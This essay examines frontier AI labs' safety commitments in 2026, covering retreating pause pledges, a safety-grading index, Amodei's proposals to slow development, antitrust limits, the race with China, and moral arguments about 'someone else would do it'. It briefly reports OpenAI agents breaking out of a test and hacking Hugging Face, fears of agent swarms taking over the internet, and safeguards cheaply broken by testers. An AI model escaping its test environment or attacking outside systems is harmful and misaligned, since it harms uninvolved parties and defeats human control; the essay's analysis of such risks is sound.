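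The retreat was also more gradual than the headlines suggested. A footnote in the October 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, so labs may copy one another's exceptions as well as their safeguards. In May 2025, days before it first applied the third safety level to a model, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by an employee mattered much less. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy before February 2026 and five more by July 8.

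Google and Meta published new frameworks in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's revision, and the institute's reviewers found that both had backed away from earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic's revision may have made this easier, because companies lose less by giving up a promise once the company best known for safety has done so. Google and Meta may equally have been responding to the same competition as Anthropic. California law may also have contributed, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which gives them a reason to promise less.

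These changes are hard to reconcile with what the companies agreed to in Seoul, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. They made no exception for careless rivals. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement.

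### Grading the labs

If competition fully determined how careful a lab could be, labs under similar pressure would be about equally careful. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, each in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

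| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05, while Anthropic scored two full grades above xAI.

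The panel found fault with all five. It criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements," and OpenAI and Google over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to deaths. It faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. People had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors, and the panel saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

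The index has several weaknesses. It relies mostly on what companies publish, which favors companies that write good documents, and the institute says it cannot verify their claims. Reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized in 2025. Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts, had been Musk's paid witness against OpenAI that spring. Musk also once gave the institute $10 million, but there is little sign of favoritism toward him, as his company received an F. The index only covers evidence up to June 3, before OpenAI's pauses.

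A test of actual models supports part of the ranking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Google's result is much worse than its C for safety frameworks would suggest, so a lab can adopt a safety framework without matching its rivals' safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that another independent tracker also found large differences in how safely models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst.

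### Leaders or market position?

Money doesn't explain the differences in scores. OpenAI scores higher than Google and Meta even though it is losing money and their advertising revenue should make caution easiest for them to afford. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the differences either. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defenses that some developers already use, so Google and xAI could adopt measures that already work elsewhere.

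A lab's position in the race fits the safety grades better. The three companies with the highest grades are also among the strongest technically, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team that is behind has the most reason to take risks. The kind of customer may matter too. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than individual Grok users to ask how a supplier manages risk.

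Meta and xAI are the most useful comparison. In December 2025 the panel gave both a D. Both were trying to catch up, each belonged to a larger company controlled by one very rich man, and both faced the same American laws. Seven months later Meta had risen to a D+ and xAI had fallen to an F. Meta had published a more detailed framework that makes its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responsible for the decisions. The xAI framework that the panel graded allows a release if its expected benefits outweigh the risks found in testing, and doesn't specify who decides. For the first time, xAI also didn't return the institute's survey.

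Two companies that responded so differently to similar pressure must have had some choice, but that doesn't prove the choice was Wang's or Musk's personally. Meta also became more competitive over this period, with a model close to the frontier by April, and xAI was busy merging with SpaceX. Meta's improvement from a D to a D+ was small, and part of its rise in the ranking came from other companies falling.

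Musk's case is a reason not to judge leaders by their stated beliefs. He has warned about the dangers of AI for longer than almost any other executive, yet his lab has the lowest grade of the five. Either his warnings don't reflect his priorities as a manager, or trying to catch up with rivals has changed those priorities.

Some of a leader's apparent influence may now belong to the company. Anthropic has spent years hiring people who care about safety, and if Amodei left tomorrow, his successor would inherit those employees, the trust and a reputation worth protecting. Amodei may have been hard to replace as a founder but may be easier to replace today. The index may soon offer a better test at Google, because its evidence so far ends two months before Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis.

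The labs differ least where safety would require the most sacrifice. Their grades for governance run from B to F, but no lab scores above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Grades that low leave little room for differences to show. Still, the four labs with the best grades all weakened their promises to pause, even though their leaders are very different. The successor claim looks strong for that decision but weak for whistleblowing, disclosure and protection against misuse.

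### Restraint without a promise

Companies sometimes show restraint even after weakening their safety commitments. Six weeks after Anthropic revised its policy in February, it kept Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The revised policy had no threshold for hacking, so it didn't require this, Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint. OpenAI's pauses likewise came more than a year after it gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards.

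The lost promises can matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes, because Anthropic can end a voluntary restriction whenever it likes, and rivals don't know beforehand that it will impose one. If the labs are in an assurance game, Altman should hold back only if he expects Amodei to do the same. A promise that lapses as soon as Musk, or a company in China, is careless gives him little reason to expect that.

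## Can leaders change the terms of the race together?

A leader who would lose too much by slowing down alone may still be able to change what his rivals do. He can argue with them in public, let outsiders check that he keeps his promises, or ask for a law that binds every lab. The heads of several labs began trying to influence their rivals in September 2026.

### Agreement within a day

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years. He warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and his posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had given up his equity to leave, which made it hard to accuse him of promoting his own shares. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,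 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

OpenAI published a long policy statement at about the same time. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, backed international work on deciding when AI development should slow or stop, even if that slowed progress in OpenAI's models.

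Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared on Saturday, September 12. Altman agreed the same day, writing that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (reprinted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Huamani reported that Musk reposted the essay and added "Dario is right." Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

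Some of these endorsements came with bigger commitments than others. Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, and he said that weekend that safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing. Musk made no promises, and Hassabis could not commit Google to anything because he no longer ran Google DeepMind day to day.

Two prominent executives disagreed. Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace, and that a company whose models cause harm faces "significant liability." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also thought each company should pace itself. "The market forces are already there," he said, and he saw no need for new laws.

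Both men had commercial reasons to say this. Nvidia sells the chips that labs buy to go faster, and a coordinated slowdown might have kept Meta behind the leaders. Amodei had the opposite interest, because his company was in front. But Musk backed the slowdown even though his lab was also behind, so a company's position in the race doesn't fully predict what its leader will say.

Market forces discourage labs from selling models that disappoint buyers, but they do less to prevent the kind of accident that had just happened. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, their victims included Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had not bought the product that attacked it, so it could not punish OpenAI by switching to a competitor. Liability covers some harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a lab worth $1 trillion runs a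 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to letting the frontier labs run it. He wrote that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and should include other companies, countries and universities. Microsoft would be one of those other companies, but the worry doesn't depend on who raises it. If four or five executives can agree on how fast AI advances, they have a great deal of power over everyone else, even if they use it carefully.

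### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants labs to keep training stronger models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every lab to behave as though the accident had been its own.

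He did not support the calls for a pause in 2023, because he didn't see what researchers would have done with the time. Studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent doing so could greatly reduce the risk.

His first step is for every frontier lab to give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as employees, including desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. The second step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. The third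 is for democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the first step was unconditional. Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but it made no such promise about slowing down.

Even so, letting outside evaluators into the labs could matter a good deal if the labs are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. In 2022 OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because it didn't know that Anthropic was waiting. Evaluators inside both companies might have been able to tell OpenAI that.

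Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of manifestos by technology executives, doubts that evaluators working inside AI labs would be much use. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose severe fines, whereas evaluators would be at a lab by invitation. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from the people who fund the labs. If they earn a fifth as much, they will sooner or later apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

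Karpf's point about fines is decisive if the evaluators are meant to enforce Anthropic's promises. It matters less if they only report on them, because a rival mainly needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping its promises, and would draw its own conclusions if Anthropic threw the evaluators out. His point about pay is a problem in either role, since evaluators who hope to work for the company are not reliable. A levy on all the labs, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would help. Earlier in the year, Hassabis had proposed a similar arrangement, an industry-funded standards body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

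### How much of a slowdown does China allow?

In Amodei's view, the second step is limited because labs in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his argument that Chinese projects would run the risks American companies were taking care to avoid and, if they escaped those risks, could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-controlled drones.

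If Chinese labs carry on at full speed, American labs can delay by no more than their current lead before China catches up. That lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If American labs dropped to half speed, a seven-month lead would shrink by half a month every month and last for 14 months, in which time they would give up seven months of progress. At three-quarters speed the lead would last for 28 months, and they would again give up seven. Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, so on his own reasoning the lead is too short for what he wants to do with it.

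The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Many people in the American industry believe it does, because Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. *America First*, an online essay from the summer of 2026, points out that this belief fits badly with the fear that China will overtake. A developer that relies on a rival's models can keep up but can't easily take the lead. If followers depend on leaders, American labs could slow AI progress worldwide by slowing their own, without any treaty.

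Let L be the lead in months and d the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying American advances. When American labs slow down, that share of Chinese progress slows with them, and the total delay they can afford becomes

delay = L / (1 − d)

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American advances (d) | Delay with a 4-month lead | Delay with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 7 months |
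| 1/4 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 1/2 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 3/4 | 16 months | 28 months |

With a seven-month lead, Amodei could have his extra year if d were about 0.4, and two years if it were about 0.7. Nobody has measured d reliably. *America First* suggests measuring it, and describes its own argument as speculation. It also notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use, which suggests that d is well below 1. During a slowdown, d would probably fall, because developers with less to copy would put more effort into their own research.

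American labs could also try to lengthen their lead over China. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls in his second essay. Such controls also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors and may make the third step harder, since China has less reason to cooperate on safety with a country trying to hold it back.

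Trump and Bessent think China would refuse to slow down, and Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Chinese officials' statements in 2026 give this view some support. In September, the Chinese authorities dismissed the American labs' fears, and according to *America First*, Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI. That phrase suggests they would resist any agreement that preserved the American lead.

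But China could refuse to be frozen in second place and still accept some limits. It has agreed to an incident hotline and to talks. As long as Washington rejects a pause, nobody can know how Beijing would respond to an offer of a mutual one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recommends in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, American labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

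Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown. A seven-month lead would allow even five years only if d were nearly 0.9, so an agreement with China is nearly essential if he is right about the time needed. An agreement may not be so essential if Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never says what a Chinese lead would consist of. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and engineers to build drones in large numbers. He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Beijing will control Chinese AI. This is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes covers both possibilities. His best objection is that a very large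 American lead might itself be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed the lead was about to become permanent, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while they still could.

### What rivals may agree on

American labs can't simply settle the second step among themselves. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. OpenAI can decide on its own to hold a model back for three months without breaking antitrust law, but if Altman and Amodei agree that each will do so, their customers could argue that the two companies conspired to deprive them of better products, and could sue for three times their losses.

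Good intentions are not a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court answered that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is harmful. An earlier case against the big American carmakers shows why the law is so strict. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, in effect pacing a technology together at the public's expense. They settled without admitting guilt.

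The law most restricts the promises that would be most useful. In an assurance game, a leader wants to say "I will wait if you will." A lawyer may treat this as an offer to a competitor, and the competitor's acceptance as an agreement. Amodei's unconditional promise to admit evaluators avoids the problem because it needs no reply. He acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

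Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He and Amodei can both be right. Companies can copy one another's safety practices, publish their own plans and lobby together for a law, but a shared limit on how fast they develop AI is much riskier legally. The Justice Department could announce that it won't sue over such a limit, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue, so only Congress can reliably protect the labs from lawsuits.

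### What had happened by December

On September 29, President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their own companies, Pichai for Google, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control for frontier models:

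1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, creates no new legal duties and sets no limit on speed. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices. It also quotes the accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." This is very close to what Zuckerberg had been saying, which helps explain why he could sign the same document as Amodei.

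Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI already had people doing roughly what the second layer requires, and executives didn't listen to them. The fourth layer might help if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive.

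| Amodei's step | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every frontier lab | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI had promised to admit them. All six signatories of the accord had accepted outside auditors or evaluators in principle. |
| Standards and speed limits agreed among democracies | The six companies had agreed to meet about standards. They had no shared speed limit. |
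| Agreements with China | The White House had taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments were discussing a wider dialogue. |

The hotline came out of a state visit that Trump hosted in September, and Amodei applauded it. It still falls some way short of even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A harder agreement would have both countries test their models before release. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that either country would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

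### A speed limit in law

Amodei published his second essay on November 30 and addressed it largely to Congress. He wanted labs to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier lab would have to let evaluators in. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In June, he had already called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

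The newest idea was a waiting period. A lab that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. Amodei is worried about each model building the next one faster than people can understand it. A wait after each such model would slow that process, and labs could still sell the models in the meantime.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version at once. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the company said it would wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum it wanted from the law, and it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading. Investors evidently didn't expect these steps to cost the company much.

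Lifland and his colleagues estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime. These estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges, and the longest delays assume that a lab waits after every small improvement from January 2027 onward. But they suggest that a rule about how labs use their models may matter much more than a single delay in pre-training, even one three times as long as the wait the rule requires.

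Lifland supports the waiting period and would like a longer one. He would also rather limit the computing power that labs may use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a danger threshold, because decisions about thresholds depend on risk assessments that nobody yet knows how to make well.

### Do the labs need permission?

The day after Amodei's first essay, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks companies don't need Washington's permission to be careful, and that liability for defective products, rather than a system of official approvals, should discipline them. He also told CBS News that the public alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

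The dare is fair. No law required Anthropic to train its next model on schedule, and its later actions show that it could do more on its own than it had offered in September. A leader who says the danger is grave should expect people to ask what he will do about it before Congress acts.

Anthropic's usual answer is that a pause by one lab would only "change who the front-runner is" (quoted second-hand in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That doesn't apply to steps too small to make a lab lose its place in the race. But Sacks's position has a gap too, because a purely voluntary slowdown rewards the least careful lab.

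In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because risk assessments, licensed testers and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a small lab as for a large one, and a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford them more easily than a newcomer. Karpf makes the same charge, but unlike Sacks, who wants fewer rules, he wants tougher ones that the industry doesn't write. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei's proposals would require other companies to do what Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his own company's listing.

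Some details of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it. A waiting period would also burden the leading lab at least as much as its rivals, because it has the strongest model and gains most from using it. The rules on testing and evaluators look more self-serving, because Anthropic has a head start in those areas.

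Whatever Amodei's motives, Congress can judge each rule by its effects. It could exempt companies that don't train frontier models, have the government choose and pay the evaluators, and decide how long the wait should be. Karpf asks why a chief executive should set the pace. A chief executive shouldn't, but he may propose one and let Congress decide. So far Congress has shown little sign of taking up the proposal, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

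### Did the essay cause the shift?

The rivals who changed their minds within a day in September had probably been close to doing so already, so Amodei may have been less influential than the speed of the agreement suggests. The employees' petition dated from July, OpenAI had already paused some of its training, and Lehane's statement came out before the essay did. Altman said his company had been discussing the subject for weeks, and Musk had been giving warnings for years.

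Events that would have happened without the essay had also pushed the labs in the same direction. Connor Martin, a Council on Foreign Relations expert and former Treasury official, calls the essay the most immediate cause of the public debate. But he traces the broader change to the attack on Hugging Face, evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons, and the growing number of scientists raising the alarm.

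Amodei changed what the leaders knew about one another. Before September 12, each of them may have suspected that the others would accept a slower pace. Afterward they had said so publicly, and anyone who denied it later would have to explain himself. Such statements help in an assurance game, but they don't show that a rival will hold back when it has a lot to lose by doing so. The episode also revealed that Zuckerberg would not join, which a leader hoping for a voluntary slowdown needed to know.

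Even without the essay, another lab would very probably have called for a slowdown that autumn, and OpenAI had nearly done so. The essay's contribution is easier to see in the access promised to outside evaluators. Lehane had asked for "independent-assessment requirements," which could have meant an occasional visit. Amodei offered evaluators a permanent desk, and Altman promised the same within hours.

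## If someone else would do it anyway, is it all right to do it?

Whatever the leaders agree on, one of them will sometimes be right that a rival would do what he declined to do. That alone doesn't make it all right for him to do it. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether this reasoning can justify an act, usually with weapons scientists as their examples. More recently, economists have offered people small sums of money to test how the excuse that someone else would do it anyway affects their behavior.

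### The chemist and his rival

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

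A utilitarian judges an act by how much well-being it produces for everyone, and so should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams objects that utilitarians find this answer too obvious. In his second example, soldiers in a small South American town are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen of the villagers if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams accepts that Jim perhaps ought to shoot, but doubts that this is obvious either.

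Williams thinks utilitarians overlook the special responsibility people have for their own acts. If George refuses, the research that follows is his rival's doing. Utilitarians hold George responsible for it as well, because he could have slowed it down. This is the doctrine of negative responsibility. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), Williams thinks it makes us responsible for too much.

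He also connects the case with integrity. George's opposition to chemical warfare is part of who he is. If he has to set it aside whenever a keener chemist applies for the same job, how he lives depends on his rivals' convictions rather than his own.

### Counting the consequences properly

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He understands why people distrust the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he defends consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong, and he thinks we should answer the excuse by counting the results properly.

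People often misjudge the consequences of their actions when each person's share of a harm is small. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans. A week later they want to do it again but feel guilty. One of them notices that each bowl holds a hundred beans and that nobody would miss a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch.

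He applies this only to harms that grow by degrees. An election is different, because a vote that doesn't change the winner contributes nothing to the result. The pressure that labs put on one another to hurry grows by degrees, so a lab can't dismiss its contribution just because it is small.

The bandits would have a better excuse if other bandits were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, because the villagers would then lose their lunch whatever any one bandit decided. Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because the answer depends on what "that" means. If it means accepting a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, everyone could do it without making anything worse.

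He relies on side effects instead. A scientist who takes the weapons job can't spend those years on something useful, whereas his rival might not have done anything useful with the time. If he refuses on principle, he makes such work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts but plans to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed, he has to deceive his employer every day, and may find it hard not to deceive other people too.

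Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to make taking the job wrong. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it. Williams similarly thinks that George isn't a public enough figure to set a precedent. But Glover makes an exception for people as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose example can have an enormous effect.

The head of a frontier lab is much more like Russell than George. Governments, employees and rivals all notice when he turns down a contract or delays a model. Even Coxon, a little-known researcher, reached a huge audience when he resigned. So the excuse is least convincing from the people best known for using it, who also can't say they need the money, as George can.

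### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* offers another reply, which applies even if the side effects are negligible. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him just as quickly. Neither shooter made a difference, so if only differences matter, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that changes nothing on its own can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of* Mere Participation (Petersson, 2004) examines this reply closely.

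This reply fits the AI race better than it fits George. Only one chemist takes the job, and his rival has only applied for it. The labs, like the two gunmen, are all doing the thing in question. If five labs are reckless, and any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened without its involvement. On Parfit's principle, none of them can use this as a defense.

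But Parfit withdrew the principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft, he wrote of his earlier argument, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He had come to think that we never need to appeal to what people do together to decide what each should do.

He explains this with a case from the philosopher Donald Regan. You and I must each choose A or B without talking to each other. The result is best if we both choose B, second-best if we both choose A, and bad if we choose differently. If you are going to choose A, I should choose A too. So if we both choose A, each of us acts rightly given what the other does, but together we do worse than we could have. An assurance game between two labs has the same basic structure, with A as racing and B as holding back.

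Parfit sees no contradiction in this, because a group can act wrongly even when each member acts rightly, just as people who are weak individually can be strong together. But only individuals make decisions, so only individuals can deserve blame. If each of us had good reason to expect the other to choose A, nobody is to blame for the worse result.

Much then depends on whether the reason was good. Parfit separates what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe, and adds that unreasonable beliefs can't justify anything. Two people who both want the best result, and know this about each other, should usually expect each other to aim for it. They might fail to get it if a believable joker told each that the other would choose A. The rumor about Anthropic's chatbot seems to have had much the same effect on OpenAI in 2022.

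The gunmen also seem to be in the wrong under the draft's principle. Neither could be certain that the other would hit. If there was a 90 percent chance that the other bullet would kill, firing a second one added up to ten percentage points to the risk of death. That added risk is enough to condemn the shot without counting the two as a set. The later view therefore seems better for deciding what to do, and it is harder for lab leaders to satisfy than it first appears, because a leader who has never tried to find out whether his rivals would slow down can't claim to know that they wouldn't.

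### The best case for going ahead

*If I don't do it somebody else will*, in the online magazine Butterflies and Wheels, quickly rejects the excuse in its title on the mistaken ground that consequentialists think any act with bad consequences is wrong. Consequentialists compare an act with the alternatives, which is why they approve of a surgeon who removes a leg to save a life. If the alternative to a careful company's model is a careless company's model, a consequentialist has to compare the harm from each.

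If the rival is certain to take the company's place, the sum given at the beginning simplifies to H(own) − H(rival). If the company would do 100 units of harm and the rival 130, going ahead prevents 30 units. A leader who refuses keeps his conscience clear, but other people suffer those 30 additional units of harm.

Glover argues against what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover answers with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. Other sinners catch hold of her to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover's moral is that people can be too possessive about their own virtue.

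This is a serious argument, and it would be strange to tell the people who suffer the additional harm that somebody's integrity was worth it. But people who rely on it usually leave out the obligations that come with it. They have to be more careful than the rival, and stay more careful when competition makes that expensive. If market pressure raises the harm from their own company from 100 to 125, the benefit of going ahead falls from 30 to 5, and speeding up the race even slightly could cancel it.

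If the two companies are equally dangerous, the benefit is zero. Neither going ahead nor refusing then does any extra harm, so the leader's only remaining reason for going ahead is what he or his company stands to gain. Butterflies and Wheels notes, fairly, that people mostly use the excuse when they would lose something by refusing. Its example is Tony Blair, who said as prime minister in 2002 that if Britain closed its defense industry, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply."

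Blair's claim may also be false in many cases. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls it the inconsequence argument and replies that sales to oppressive governments often leave those governments' victims worse off than if the seller had refused. Another supplier might, for instance, deliver later or charge more, so the government would have fewer weapons when it wanted to use them.

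Jim's case also differs from the AI race because the men against the wall understand the situation and are begging him to accept the captain's offer. Nobody has asked the head of an AI company to take a risk on the public's behalf to keep someone worse from taking it. He could ask a legislature for that permission, and his argument is much stronger if he would accept a refusal.

### Complicity

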